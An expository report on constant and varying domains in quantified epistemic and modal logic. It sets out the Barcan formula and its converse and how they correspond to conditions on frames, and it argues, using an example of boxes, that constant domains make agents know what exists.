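# Constant and Varying Domains in Quantified Epistemic and Modal Logic

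## Knowledge, possible worlds and quantifiers

Epistemic logic is the study of which claims about knowledge and belief follow from which. Its basic formula Kφ means "the agent knows that φ". Quantified epistemic logic adds the quantifiers ∀ ("every") and ∃ ("some"), so it can distinguish knowing of each thing that it has a property from knowing that everything has it. Quantifiers range over a collection of individuals called the domain. Since logicians analyse knowledge in terms of the situations an agent cannot rule out, they have to specify a domain for each situation. The domain is the same in every situation in a constant-domain semantics, but may differ between situations in a varying-domain semantics. This choice determines whether an agent can be ignorant of what exists and affects which laws of quantification hold.

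### Worlds and alternatives

A world here is a way things might be, complete at least in the respects that matter to the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains the idea with Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The yard may or may not contain a hen, which would cluck all the time, and may or may not contain a dog, which would never bark, so there are four possible worlds. Suppose there is a hen and no dog. Zoe hears the hen, so she can rule out the two worlds without one. She cannot tell by listening whether there is also a dog, so her alternatives, the worlds compatible with what she knows, are the world with only a hen and the world with both animals.

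A Kripke model, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke, has three components, W, R and V. W is a non-empty set of worlds. R is the accessibility relation: wRv means that an agent in w cannot rule out v. V is a valuation, which fixes the worlds at which each basic sentence is true. Truth is always truth at a world. "Not" and "and" work as they do elsewhere in logic, and the clause for knowledge is this:

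Kφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that wRv.

Zoe therefore knows that there is a hen, since both her alternatives have one. She does not know that there is a dog, because one of the alternatives, the actual world, has none. The clause also applies to sentences about knowledge. At both alternatives, Zoe does not know that there is a dog, so she knows that she does not know it. If there are several agents, each has their own relation, and a subscript on K shows whose knowledge is meant.

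K is thus a kind of universal quantifier over worlds. Its counterpart ¬K¬φ is true when φ holds in at least one alternative, that is, when φ is compatible with everything the agent knows. It also follows that an agent who knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, always knows ψ, and that she knows every formula that is true at all worlds of all models. Real agents do not know this much, and the literature calls this the problem of logical omniscience. The agent's knowledge of all such formulas matters for the choice of domains. If a semantics makes some claim about what exists true at every world of every model, every agent knows that claim, and no model can represent an agent who is ignorant of it.

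### Conditions on accessibility

So far, R can be any relation between worlds. Logicians restrict it to capture principles about knowledge, and each of the best-known conditions on R matches a principle exactly. For any set of worlds and any relation R on it, the principle holds in every model with those worlds and that relation if and only if R meets the condition.

| Condition | Definition, for all worlds w, v, u | Principle | Meaning for the agent |
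|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | wRw | Kφ → φ | What she knows is true |
| Symmetric | if wRv, then vRw | φ → K¬K¬φ | If φ is true, she knows that she cannot rule it out |
| Transitive | if wRv and vRu, then wRu | Kφ → KKφ | If she knows something, she knows that she knows it |
| Euclidean | if wRv and wRu, then vRu | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | If she does not know something, she knows that she does not |

The system S5 has all four principles, though the first and the last are enough to derive it. If a relation R is reflexive and Euclidean and wRv holds, then reflexivity gives wRw, and the Euclidean condition gives vRw, so R is symmetric. If vRu also holds, the Euclidean condition applied to vRw and vRu gives wRu, so R is transitive. R is therefore an equivalence relation, which sorts the worlds into groups within which the agent cannot tell one world from another. Zoe's four worlds fall into two groups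 of two.

Hardly anyone disputes that only truths can be known, but the other principles are open to dispute. Timothy Williamson denies that one always knows that one knows, because much knowledge rests on slightly inexact observation. Jaakko Hintikka, whose book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) founded the approach, accepted that principle but rejected the principle that one always knows when one does not know something. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument, a situation in which the agent has learned something more is an alternative to her present one, but her present situation is not an alternative to the later one, because she knows less in it. Accessibility is therefore not symmetric, and given the other principles Hintikka accepted, it cannot be Euclidean either.

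S5 is still the standard idealisation, especially in computer science and game theory, where theorists want agents with a complete overview of their own information. This idealisation is useful for studying domains because, if even an S5 agent can fail to know what exists, poor introspection cannot explain her ignorance.

### Quantifiers and rigid variables

In Zoe's model, "There is a hen in the yard" is a single unanalysed sentence. Talking about individuals requires predicates, names and variables, so the model must also include a domain and, for each world, the set of individuals each predicate applies to. The textbook chapter *Modal Predicate Logic* gives an example with two individuals, Aristotle and Boethius, and two worlds, w and v, both accessible from w. The predicate F applies to both men at w but only to Boethius at v. "Aristotle is F" is therefore true at w, but "The agent knows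 that Aristotle is F" is false at w because Aristotle is not F at v.

What about Fx, where x is a variable? It has no truth value until x stands for someone. An assignment, for which logicians usually write g, pairs each variable with an individual, and one evaluates formulas at a world under an assignment. The formula ∀xφ is true at w under g if φ is true at w under every assignment that differs from g at most in the individual it pairs with x; for ∃xφ one such assignment is enough. The clause for knowledge hardly changes:

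Kφ is true at w under g if and only if φ is true under g at every world v such that wRv.

The same g occurs on both sides, so x stands for the same individual at w and at each of its alternatives. A term that picks out the same individual at every world is rigid, so variables are rigid. In the example, let x stand for Boethius. Fx is true at both worlds, so KFx is true at w. ∃xKFx is therefore also true at w, which means that there is someone whom the agent knows to be F.

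Names and descriptions, unlike variables, can pick out different individuals at different alternatives. Suppose someone introduces "Julius" as a name for whoever invented the zip. We can then be sure that Julius invented the zip without knowing who did. At some of our alternatives "Julius" picks out Benjamin Franklin and at others Whitcomb Judson. *Modal Predicate Logic* gives a good reason not to let variables vary in this way. Suppose x could stand for any function from worlds to individuals, and that at each alternative somebody or other is F. Some function then picks out, at each alternative, a person who is F there. If x stands for that function, KFx is true, and so is ∃xKFx. Anyone who knew that somebody had committed a murder would therefore know, of some x, that x had committed it. Admitting only some of the functions can prevent this, but making variables rigid is simpler. A drawback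 of rigid variables is that, in the constant-domain semantics, the agent counts as knowing that x = y whenever x and y stand for the same individual.

### Knowing that and knowing who

With rigid variables in place, the order of K and a quantifier makes a difference. Let Alice have two alternatives. At the actual world Bill is president; at the other, George is. Both men exist at both worlds. Compare:

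K∃x(x = president)

∃xK(x = president)

The first formula is true if someone is president at each of Alice's alternatives, even if it is not the same person each time. Bill is president at the actual world and George at the other, so the formula is true and Alice knows that someone is president. The second formula requires a single individual, chosen at the actual world, who is president at every alternative. Bill is not president at George's world, George is not president at Bill's, and no one else is president at either. The second formula is therefore false, and there is no one whom Alice knows to be president. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge de dicto, knowledge that something is so, and the second de re, knowledge about a particular thing.

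Ordinary rules of inference can fail in formulas containing K. In logic without K, "someone is tall" always follows from "the president is tall". But suppose that in the same model the president at each of the two worlds is the only tall person there, so Bill is short at George's world and George is short at Bill's. Alice knows that the president is tall, but it does not follow that there is someone she knows to be tall, because "president" is not rigid.

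On Hintikka's de re analysis of knowing who, Bob knows who murdered Dave if there is some x such that Bob knows that x murdered Dave. Linguists also recognise a more demanding reading, on which Bob knows who came to the party only if, for each person, he knows that they came or knows that they did not. In symbols, this is ∀x(K Came(x) ∨ K¬Came(x)). Here ∀ stands outside K, so it ranges over the people who actually exist. The formula can be true whether or not Bob knows that those are all the people there are.

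∀xKφ and K∀xφ differ in the same way. ∀xKφ means that the agent knows, of each thing, that it is φ, while K∀xφ means that she knows that everything is φ.

### A box too many and a person too few

Ann has checked boxes a, b and c and found each of them red. There are no other boxes, but she cannot rule out a fourth box, d, which would be blue.

Suppose there are three boxes, and Ann knows of each one that it is red. It seems clear that she does not know that every box is red, since for all she knows there is also a blue one she has not seen. She would need more information, such as a reliable report that there are only three boxes. A clerk who is unsure how many people a company employs is in the same position, but card players usually are not, because they know exactly which cards are in the deck.

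The natural way to model Ann's ignorance is to give her an alternative containing a box, d, that the actual world lacks. Now suppose that d does exist and that Ann is an S5 agent. If she could not rule out a fourth box when there were three, then by symmetry she cannot rule out that there are only three when there are four. By the clause for K, she knows of d that it is blue if and only if d is blue at all her alternatives, and d does not exist at one of them.

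This difficulty arises for any individual, not just for ones the agent has never met. Let x stand for Bill, and suppose that Alice considers possible a world in which Bill doesn't exist. K Tall(x) is true only if Tall(x) is also true at that world, with x still standing for Bill. But Bill is neither among the tall people there nor among the short ones. A sentence about the president could be evaluated using whoever is president at that world, but a rigid variable doesn't allow this. One can either restrict the domains so that the case never arises, most simply by making them all the same, or let them differ and find a rule for sentences about absent individuals.

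These questions first arose in the study of necessity. Barcan (1946), in *A Functional Calculus of First Order Based on Strict Implication*, added quantifiers to one of C. I. Lewis's modal systems and took as an axiom that if possibly something is φ, then something is possibly φ. This is a form of what is now called the Barcan formula. With K in place of "necessarily", the formula permits the step from Ann's knowledge of each box to knowledge about all of them. Barcan proved the converse as a theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* (2024), hers was the first published construction of quantified modal systems, and she did not at that time discuss the semantics of the two formulas. Prior (1956), in *Modality and quantification in S5*, showed that the formula need not be an axiom in S5, because it can be deduced there, and named it after Barcan. Hintikka's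 1962 book then applied possible worlds to knowledge. In Kripke's models of 1959, all the worlds of a model shared a single domain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modern Origins of Modal Logic*, in 1963 he worked out how conditions on accessibility match modal principles and then, in a further paper, gave each world its own domain. In these later models ∀x means "for all existing x", as Goldblatt and Hodkinson put it in *Commutativity of Quantifiers in Varying-Domain Kripke Models*, and Kripke found counterexamples to both the Barcan formula and its converse. He pointed out that the usual proof of the converse depends on taking a theorem with a free variable and declaring it necessary as it stands. Prior's derivation contains a step of the same kind, which fails if one reads the free variable as short for "for every x".

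## Constant, growing and varying domains

Kripke's models of 1959 have a single domain, and his later models have a domain for each world. Growing domains are an intermediate case: they may differ from world to world, but only by gaining individuals from a world to its alternatives. The choice among the three determines whether the inference from ∀xKφ to K∀xφ is sound, and whether its converse is. For an S5 agent, growing domains are equivalent to constant domains.

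### The three kinds of model

A constant-domain model consists of a set of worlds W, an accessibility relation R, a valuation V and a single non-empty set D of individuals, which is the domain of every world. Assignments take their values from D. Therefore ∀xφ is true at w under an assignment g if and only if φ is true at w under every assignment that differs from g at most in the value of x.

In a varying-domain model, a function gives each world w its own domain, D(w). The outer domain contains every individual that belongs to at least one of these domains. Assignments take their values from the outer domain, so a variable can stand for an individual that is missing from the world at which one evaluates a formula. The quantifier must not range over such individuals, so its clause contains an extra condition:

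∀xφ is true at w under g if and only if φ is true at w under every assignment that maps x to a member of D(w) and agrees with g on all other variables.

For ∃xφ, one such assignment is enough. The clause for K is unchanged. A quantifier's range therefore depends on whether it is inside or outside the scope of K. At w, the quantifier in ∀xKφ ranges over D(w), while the quantifier in K∀xφ ranges over the domain of each alternative to w in turn.

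A growing-domain model is a varying-domain model in which every member of D(w) is also a member of D(v) whenever wRv. The clause for ∀ is the same as for varying domains. A model with equal domains also counts as growing, since the term has nothing to do with time here and allows domains to stay the same.

In a model with growing domains, anything that exists at a world w also exists at every world reachable from w in one or more steps. If the variables initially stand for things that exist at w, no sentence ever has to be evaluated at a world where one of those things is absent. Wang (2017) relies on this in *A New Modal Framework for Epistemic Logic*. Wang's logic has a single operator for "there is something of which the agent knows that it is φ", and a formula is valid if it is true at every world under all assignments whose values exist at that world. Fitting (1998), in *On Quantified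 Modal Logic*, calls models with growing domains monotonic, and finds them technically pleasant but harder to characterise philosophically than constant or varying domain models.

Definitions vary a little between authors. Fitting and *Modal Predicate Logic* require every world to contain something. Lyon and Orlandelli (2023), in *Nested Sequents for Quantified Modal Logics*, allow empty worlds as long as at least one world in the model is not empty. They also reserve "varying" for domains that are neither constant nor increasing nor decreasing, whereas in this report it means only that no restriction applies.

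A more important difference is that *Modal Predicate Logic* makes every atomic sentence about an individual false at worlds where that individual does not exist. Fitting allows such sentences to be true, so "Pegasus is a mythological beast" can be true at a world without Pegasus. The examples below follow the rule in *Modal Predicate Logic*, but the correspondences hold under either rule.

### Three principles and their conditions

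The existence predicate E(x) is short for ∃y(y = x), "something is identical to x". By the clause for ∃, it is true at w exactly when x stands for a member of D(w). With its help one can state three principles about what an agent knows:

- **Barcan formula (BF):** ∀xKφ → K∀xφ
- **Converse Barcan formula (CBF):** K∀xφ → ∀xKφ
- **Known existence:** ∀xKE(x)

Under BF, if the agent knows of each thing that it satisfies φ, then the agent knows that everything satisfies φ. CBF is the converse. Both are schemas with infinitely many instances, one for each formula φ. Known existence is a single formula, true when the agent knows of each existing thing that it exists.

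BF has an equivalent form that is sometimes easier to judge. Substituting ¬φ for φ and contraposing gives ¬K¬∃xφ → ∃x¬K¬φ. That is, if, for all the agent knows, something is φ, then there is something that, for all she knows, is φ. Ann's case seems to be a counterexample. For all she knows, some box is blue, but there is no box that, for all she knows, is blue, because there are only three boxes and she has seen the colour of each.

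Whether these principles hold depends on the frame, which consists of a model's worlds, accessibility relation and domains, without its valuation. A principle is valid on a frame if it is true at every world under every valuation.

| Principle | Valid on a frame if and only if | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| BF | whenever wRv, D(v) is included in D(w) | Domains never grow |
| CBF | whenever wRv, D(w) is included in D(v) | Domains never shrink |
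| Known existence | whenever wRv, D(w) is included in D(v) | Domains never shrink |

For BF, suppose that domains never grow and that ∀xKφ is true at w. Let v be any alternative to w and d any member of D(v). Since domains never grow, d is also in D(w). Kφ is therefore true of d at w, so φ is true of d at v. Since d was an arbitrary member of D(v), ∀xφ is true at v. Since v was an arbitrary alternative to w, K∀xφ is true at w.

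Suppose that a domain grows somewhere, so that wRv and some d belongs to D(v) but not to D(w). BF is then refuted by a valuation on which Blue applies to d at v and to nothing else at any world. Since d is not in D(w), no member of D(w) is blue at any alternative to w, so ∀xK¬Blue(x) is true at w. But d exists at v and is blue there, so ∀x¬Blue(x) is false at v, and K∀x¬Blue(x) is false at w.

For CBF, suppose that domains never shrink and that K∀xφ is true at w. Let d be any member of D(w) and v any alternative to w. Then ∀xφ is true at v and d is in D(v), so φ is true of d at v. Since this holds at every alternative, Kφ is true of d at w. Since this holds for every d in D(w), ∀xKφ is true at w.

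If a domain shrinks, so that wRv and some d in D(w) is missing from D(v), then CBF fails at w when φ is E(x). The quantifier at each world ranges over the things that exist there, so ∀xE(x) is true at every world of every model, and K∀xE(x) is true at w. But E(x) is false of d at v, so the agent at w does not know of d that it exists. This makes ∀xKE(x) false at w, so known existence fails too. If domains never shrink, every member of D(w) exists at all alternatives to w, and ∀xKE(x) is true at w. The textbook and Takeda's *Frame definability in second-order arithmetic* (2026) refute CBF in nearly the same way, using an ordinary predicate that applies at w and at v to exactly the things that exist there.

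Fitting points out an advantage of ∀xKE(x) over the schema. A particular instance of CBF can be true even though domains shrink, because the predicates in it happen to apply to the right things. ∀xKE(x) contains no predicate except identity, and no valuation can change what identity means. If the formula is true throughout a single model, that settles the matter for the frame, and every instance of CBF is valid on it. Fitting also finds a single formula that can replace BF, though this one has a free variable:

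¬K¬E(x) → E(x)

If x exists for all the agent knows, then x exists, where x may be any member of the outer domain. Putting ∀x in front would make the formula trivial, because at w the quantifier ranges only over things that exist at w. Counterexamples to the Barcan formula (BF) depend on individuals that do not exist at w.

A constant domain neither grows nor shrinks, so all three principles are valid on constant-domain frames. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019), which axiomatises a logic of knowledge for planning problems, uses BF to ensure constant domains. BF excludes growth, and CBF, already provable in the basic system, excludes shrinkage. Together, BF and CBF guarantee equal domains only for worlds that accessibility connects, so two unconnected groups of worlds can still have different domains. Lyon and Orlandelli associate the stronger condition,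 that all worlds have the same domain, with a different principle, the classical inference from "everything is φ" to "y is φ" for any y.

Corsi (2003), in *BF, CBF and Lewis Semantics*, argues that the duality between BF and CBF suggested by the table is not intrinsic to their meaning. The proofs are asymmetric, because only the refutation of CBF depends on how the semantics handles absent individuals. It considers d at a world where d does not exist, while the refutation of BF considers d at a world where it exists and is blue. If knowing x to be φ required only that φ be true of x at the alternatives where x exists, CBF would be valid on every frame, because ∀xφ already covers x wherever x exists. BF would still fail wherever domains grow.

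Takeda asks how much mathematics is needed to prove the correspondences. To refute BF or CBF on a frame, one decides where a predicate applies and then assumes that this settles the truth value of every formula at every world, however many operators the formula contains. On infinite frames, that assumption is substantial. Takeda proves that the correspondences for BF and CBF are each equivalent to the strong axiom system ACA₀⁺, over a weak background theory that roughly captures computable mathematics. Small finite models avoid this difficulty because one can calculate the truth value of any formula at any of their worlds.

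### Ann's boxes

A model of Ann's situation needs two worlds, u with the three boxes she has checked and v with those three and a fourth. For simplicity, the domains contain only boxes.

| | World u | World v |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | a, b, c | a, b, c, d |
| Red applies to | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| Blue applies to | nothing | d |

Whichever of u and v is actual, Ann cannot rule out either one, so each world is accessible from itself and from the other. This makes R an equivalence relation and Ann an S5 agent. The example depends on u and v having different domains. *Semantics for Modal Predicate Logic* observes that someone can be unsure how many things there are, and that a model of this uncertainty must let the domain of quantification vary from world to world.

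Suppose that u is actual. Boxes a, b and c are red at both u and v, so Ann knows of each that it is red. They are the only members of D(u), so ∀xK Red(x) is true at u. But v also contains d, which is blue, so ∀xRed(x) is false at v. Since v is one of Ann's alternatives, she does not know that every box is red, and K∀xRed(x) is false at u. BF therefore fails at u when φ is Red(x).

Now suppose that v is actual. ∀xE(x) is true at both worlds, as it is at every world, so K∀xE(x) is true at v. For ∀xKE(x) to be true at v, Ann would have to know of each of the four boxes that it exists. She knows this of a, b and c, which exist at both worlds. But d does not exist at u, which is one of her alternatives, so she does not know that d exists, and KE(x) is false at v when x stands for d. Hence ∀xKE(x) is false at v, and CBF fails there when φ is E(x).

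| Formula | At u | At v |
|---|---|---|
| ∀xRed(x) | true | false |
| K∀xRed(x) | false | false |
| ∀xK Red(x) | true | false |
| K∀xE(x) | true | true |
| ∀xKE(x) | true | false |

Each principle fails at only one of the two worlds. CBF holds at u for every φ, because everything that exists at u also exists at v, so an agent at u who knows that everything is φ knows of each thing there that it is φ. BF holds at v for a similar reason. If Ann knows of each of the four boxes at v that it is φ, then φ is true of all four at v and of the three that exist at u, so she knows that everything is φ. BF can fail at u because the domain grows from u to v, and CBF can fail at v because the domain shrinks from v to u.

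Ann has the same alternatives at both worlds, so her information is the same at both. Any sentence that begins with K and has no free variables therefore has the same truth value at u and v, as the table shows. But ∀xK Red(x) and ∀xKE(x) change from true to false, because their quantifier is outside K and ranges over the boxes that exist at each world, whether or not Ann has any evidence of them.

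At u, Ann knows of every box that it exists, so ∀xKE(x) is true there. She does not know that it is true, because it is false at v. Since an S5 agent always knows what she knows, Ann knows of each of the boxes a, b and c that she knows it to exist, but she does not know that these are all the boxes. So BF fails at u again, now with KE(x) for φ.

### Growing domains collapse in S5

Ann's model violates the growing domains condition only at the step from v back to u, where d disappears. The step from u to v meets the condition, since v has everything that u has. If the accessibility relation is an equivalence relation, growing domains must be the same at any two related worlds. Suppose wRv. Growing domains require that D(w) be included in D(v). By symmetry vRw, so D(v) must also be included in D(w), and the two domains are equal.

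The same argument applies to domains that never grow, so on a frame with a symmetric relation, BF is valid if and only if CBF is. Lyon and Orlandelli's rules for a logic with symmetry and BF must therefore include those for CBF, or the system could not prove some valid formulas. The result also explains in terms of models why Prior could deduce BF in S5. In systems like Barcan's, CBF is a theorem, so domains cannot shrink, and if accessibility is symmetric they cannot grow either.

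Wang's framework illustrates the collapse. It uses growing domains when accessibility can be any relation. For knowledge, Wang requires accessibility to be an equivalence relation, which makes the domains of connected worlds equal, and so assumes a single domain for the whole model. As Wang notes, separate groups of indistinguishable worlds could still have different domains. This makes no difference to the logic, because whether a sentence is true at a world w depends only on w and the worlds reachable from it. Deleting all the other worlds therefore leaves a constant-domain model in which the same sentences are true at w.

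Adding agents does not allow domains to differ between accessible worlds, provided that each agent has an equivalence relation and domains grow along all of these relations. If Ann cannot rule out v, and at v Bob cannot rule out t, then the actual world, v and t all have the same domain. So Ann cannot even wonder whether Bob suspects that there is a further box.

A similar result holds without symmetry if R is Euclidean, which is the condition for knowing what one does not know. If wRv and wRu, the Euclidean condition gives both vRu and uRv. If domains also grow, D(u) and D(v) are included in each other, so all the alternatives to w have the same domain. The domain of w itself may be smaller, unless w is among its own alternatives. Lyon and Orlandelli's proof rule for this case reflects the exception by allowing one to carry a variable from any world in a proof to any other, apart from the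 world at which the proof starts.

The exception is relevant to belief, because beliefs can be false and the actual world need not be among the agent's alternatives. Suppose there are three boxes, but the agent's only alternative is a world with four, which is accessible from itself. The relation is Euclidean, the domain grows, and the agent wrongly believes there is a fourth box. She still cannot be undecided about it, because that would require two alternatives with different domains. The exception does not arise for knowledge, because accessibility is then reflexive, so the actual world is one of the alternatives and has the same domain as the others.

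The argument can also be stated in terms of what Ann could work out herself. If domains never shrink, she knows of each thing that exists that it exists. So if there were four boxes, she would know that there were at least four. This conditional is true at every world of every growing-domain model, so she knows it too. Suppose that she does not know that there are at least four boxes. By negative introspection, she knows that she does not know this, so she can conclude from her own ignorance that there are fewer than four.

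For S5 knowledge, the choice is therefore between constant domains, which make all three principles valid, and unrestricted varying domains, which make none of them valid. Varying domains can be restricted in other ways, for instance by requiring them all to have the same number of members, but this restriction makes neither BF nor CBF valid. If the boxes were a, b and c at u but a, b and d at v, Ann would know that there were three boxes without knowing which three, and BF and CBF would both fail at u and at v.

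### Growth without symmetry

S4 is the logic of reflexive and transitive accessibility relations, which need not be symmetric. It keeps the principles that what one knows is true and that one knows that one knows it, but drops the principle that when one does not know something, one knows that one does not. Lyon and Orlandelli obtain the logic of growing domains for such relations by adding CBF to quantified S4. Removing the link from v to u turns Ann's model into an example. At u she still cannot rule out either world, but at v her only alternative is v. The relation remains reflexive and transitive, and domains now grow.

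The five formulas in the table keep their truth values at u. Ann knows of each box that it is red, but she does not know that every box is red, so BF still fails. But CBF and known existence are now valid on the frame. Since ∀xKE(x) is true at v as well, Ann knows at u that it is true, which she did not know in the original model. At v, Ann knows that d exists and is blue.

The possibility that Ann cannot exclude at u is now one in which there is a fourth box and she knows about it, rather than one in which it has escaped her notice. At u she does not know that there are four boxes. She also does not know that she does not know this, because at v she does know that there are four. This is an odd description of someone who has just examined three boxes and can remember how many she examined. The model makes better sense on Hintikka's view of alternatives, which include situations where the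 agent has learned something more. Then v is a situation Ann might be in after further inquiry.

Growing domains can represent Ann at a world with three boxes when she cannot exclude a fourth, but not at a world where the fourth box exists and she has missed it, since ∀xKE(x) is true at every world of every growing-domain model. In both S4 and S5, representing the second case requires domains that can shrink, because the missed box must be absent from at least one of her alternatives.

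## What a constant domain makes an agent know

Constant-domain models cannot represent Ann's doubt about whether there is a fourth box, or a box that she has missed. Critics object that these models misrepresent knowledge because they attribute information about what exists to every agent, even one who has no way of getting it. Judging the objection requires working out exactly what the agents in these models know, and what someone who writes K∀xφ means to say about an agent.

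### Common knowledge of the domain

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In a Kripke model, φ is common knowledge at w if it is true at every world reachable from w in any number of steps, each along the accessibility relation of some member of the group. If all these worlds have the same domain, nobody in the group can be wrong or unsure about what exists, or about whether the others know it. Assuming a constant domain therefore in effect makes the domain common knowledge.

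This is reasonable for a card game. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each hold one of three cards (red, white and blue) and see only their own. The cards can be dealt in six ways, so there are six worlds. Ann holds the red card and considers two worlds possible, which differ only in who has the white card and who has the blue. If Bob now truthfully says that he does not have the white card, Ann can conclude that he has the blue one. Her inference depends on there being no fourth card, and Bob can expect her to make it because he knows that she knows the deck. The model is wrong only for an unusual player, such as one who suspects that somebody has added an extra card.

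A constant domain suits a knowledge base about a company's staff less well. Suppose the knowledge base has records of forty employees, but the company has forty-one. If the domain consists of the employees and is constant, it has forty-one members at every world, so the knowledge base counts as knowing that there are exactly forty-one employees. It also counts as knowing of the unrecorded employee that she exists, even if it doesn't know her name or salary. Adding other people to the domain and using a predicate for employment avoids this, but then the quantifiers no longer range over only the employees.

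Because the domain is common knowledge, nobody can keep an object's existence secret. Bob cannot know that a box exists while Ann does not. The same holds for the existence of agents if they belong to the domain, as they do in *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning*. In its running example, agents move along a corridor of rooms, find out the colours of boxes and make announcements, which everyone in the same room or a neighbouring one hears. One of three agents has to learn the colour of a box and tell a second agent, while knowing that the third remains ignorant of it. This agent must keep track of where the third one is, but does not have to consider whether a fourth is listening next door, because all the agents know how many of them there are. This is acceptable in a planning problem that lists its agents, rooms and boxes in advance. If unnoticed listeners matter,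 the designer has to list them too, and then every agent knows that they exist.

### How agents know the number of things

"There are exactly three things" needs only quantifiers, identity and the usual connectives:

∃x₁∃x₂∃x₃(x₁ ≠ x₂ ∧ x₁ ≠ x₃ ∧ x₂ ≠ x₃ ∧ ∀y(y = x₁ ∨ y = x₂ ∨ y = x₃))

For each number n, the truth of "there are exactly n things" at a world depends only on the size of that world's domain. In a constant-domain model with n individuals, the sentence is therefore true at every world, and every agent knows it.

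The basic axioms of *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* leave the number of things open, and sentences of this form are optional extra axioms that fix it. Different models can have domains of different sizes, but within any one model all the agents know the right number. With the extra axiom, their knowledge follows from the rule that if φ is a theorem, so is the statement that a given agent knows φ. Applying the rule again yields their knowledge of each other's knowledge.

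The agent's knowledge of how many things there are also follows from principles about identity and quantifiers. Suppose there are three things, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for them.

1. Each thing is identical to x₁, x₂ or x₃. Since variables are rigid, a true identity between them is also true at every alternative. The agent therefore knows of each thing that it is one of the three: ∀yK(y = x₁ ∨ y = x₂ ∨ y = x₃).
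2. By BF, she knows that everything is one of the three: K∀y(y = x₁ ∨ y = x₂ ∨ y = x₃).
3. Rigidity also ensures that she knows x₁, x₂ and x₃ to be different from one another.
4. By known existence, she knows of each of them that it exists. She therefore knows that there are exactly three things.

The agent knows that there are no more than three things because of BF, and that there are no fewer because of known existence. Ann had to inspect the boxes before she knew of each that it was red, but the formula in the first step is true however little the agent has seen. With BF, that trivial fact about identity is enough to give the agent a complete inventory of what exists.

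It follows that no agent can wonder whether anything else exists. If the domain is infinite, every agent knows, for each natural number n, that there are more than n things.

An agent in a constant-domain model can still be ignorant about names. Since names need not be rigid, a clerk with "Smith" and "Smythe" on a list may not know whether they name the same person. She may therefore not know how many people the list covers, although she must know how many people there are altogether.

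### The argument against the Barcan formula

One can argue from Ann's uncertainty about a fourth box that BF is not a law of knowledge. The quantifiers here range over boxes.

1. Ann knows of each box that it is red.
2. For all she knows, there is another box, which is not red.
3. If, for all she knows, some box is not red, then she does not know that every box is red.
4. So Ann knows of each box that it is red, but she does not know that every box is red.

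The third line follows from the clause for K, so a defender of BF who accepts the possible-worlds analysis of knowledge must reject one of the first two lines.

Ann's inspections of a, b and c support the first line. She does not have to know that there are no other boxes, because "each box" is our description of the things she has inspected, and she need not be able to describe them that way. The second line requires more than the possibility of another box. If Ann knew that the only factory in the business paints all its boxes red, she would know that every box is red, however many there were. But we can suppose that she has no such knowledge and has searched only part of the warehouse. Then nothing she has seen bears on whether there is a blue box in the other part.

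A defender of BF could reply that "box" has a different range in the two lines. If the fourth box that might exist counts as one of the boxes, the first line is false, because Ann does not know of that box that it is red. If it does not count, then no alternative in a constant-domain model contains it, and the second line is false. Neither case refutes BF, but neither matches Ann's situation. In the first, the quantifier covers boxes that might exist as well as those that do, and in the second, Ann has information that her search did not give her. As long as "each box" means each existing box, I think the argument is sound, and given the third line, the only way to resist it is to change the story.

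### The argument against the converse

For CBF, suppose a red box, d, is in the locked cellar of a building, and Ann has never heard of it. The owner, who is reliable, tells her that every box in the building is red, but not how many boxes there are. Let the quantifiers range over the boxes in the building.

1. Ann knows that every box is red.
2. d is one of the boxes.
3. Ann does not know of d that it is red.
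4. So Ann knows that every box is red, but she does not know of each box that it is red.

The first line is as secure as any knowledge from testimony, and the second is part of the story. The third is the most difficult to defend. One reason to accept it is that Ann has never had d in mind. *Free Quantified Epistemic Logics* (Corsi and Orlandelli 2013) uses a similar example about belief. Someone may believe that all basketball players are taller than he is because he has never heard of Muggsy Bogues, a famously short player. Logic should not force us to conclude that he believes this of Bogues. The example is persuasive partly because the general belief is false. Knowledge, however, has to be true, so d must be red, and Ann could work out its colour as soon as she learned that it was in the building. Someone who already assumes that agents know all the consequences of what they know might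 also be willing to say that Ann knows d is red.

The clause for K provides another reason. At every alternative where d exists, d is red, because everything there is red. Ann therefore knows of d that it is red if it exists. In symbols, K(E(x) → Red(x)) is true when x stands for d, and this follows from K∀xRed(x) whether domains are constant or varying. But she may not know that d exists. If a box that does not exist at a world is not red there, she knows of d that it is red exactly when she knows of d that it exists. It is hard to see how she could know that, since the owner's statement would also have been true if the cellar had been empty.

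The argument therefore depends on the possibility that d does not exist, and it is not enough that Ann has never thought of d. The same is true in Corsi and Orlandelli's semantics, where an individual may have any number of representatives, including none, at a world compatible with what the agent knows. An agent knows something of an individual if it is true of all these representatives. If d had no representatives at any of these worlds, Ann would trivially know of d both that it was red and that it was blue. CBF fails only if some existing individual has a representative outside the domain of quantification at one of these worlds.

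Corsi and Orlandelli also mention a view, associated with Quine, Kaplan and Lewis, on which knowledge of a particular thing requires acquaintance with it. On that view, the third line is true because Ann has had no contact with d. A constant domain is then only part of the problem, because even with varying domains the usual clause for K gives an agent knowledge of things she has never met, provided that they exist at all her alternatives. The argument against BF is the stronger of the two because it does not depend on any such view.

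### Restricting the quantifier

Belardinelli and Lomuscio (2009), in *Quantified epistemic logics for reasoning about knowledge in multi-agent systems*, observe that when we describe an agent's knowledge with a sentence like "all boxes are red", we usually mean only the boxes that the agent considers. Wang likewise restricts "I know who came to the party" to the people in question. If Ann only wants to know whether the three boxes in front of her, a, b and c, are red, the domain contains just those three. She knows that they are all red, and BF holds without adding to her knowledge. The same is true of the deck of cards, and of a host who checks the guests against a list.

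The restriction does not help if the question is whether there is anything outside it. Ann is unsure whether there is a fourth box in addition to the ones she is considering. Similarly, a host who hears an unfamiliar voice in the kitchen wonders whether someone who is not on the guest list has come.

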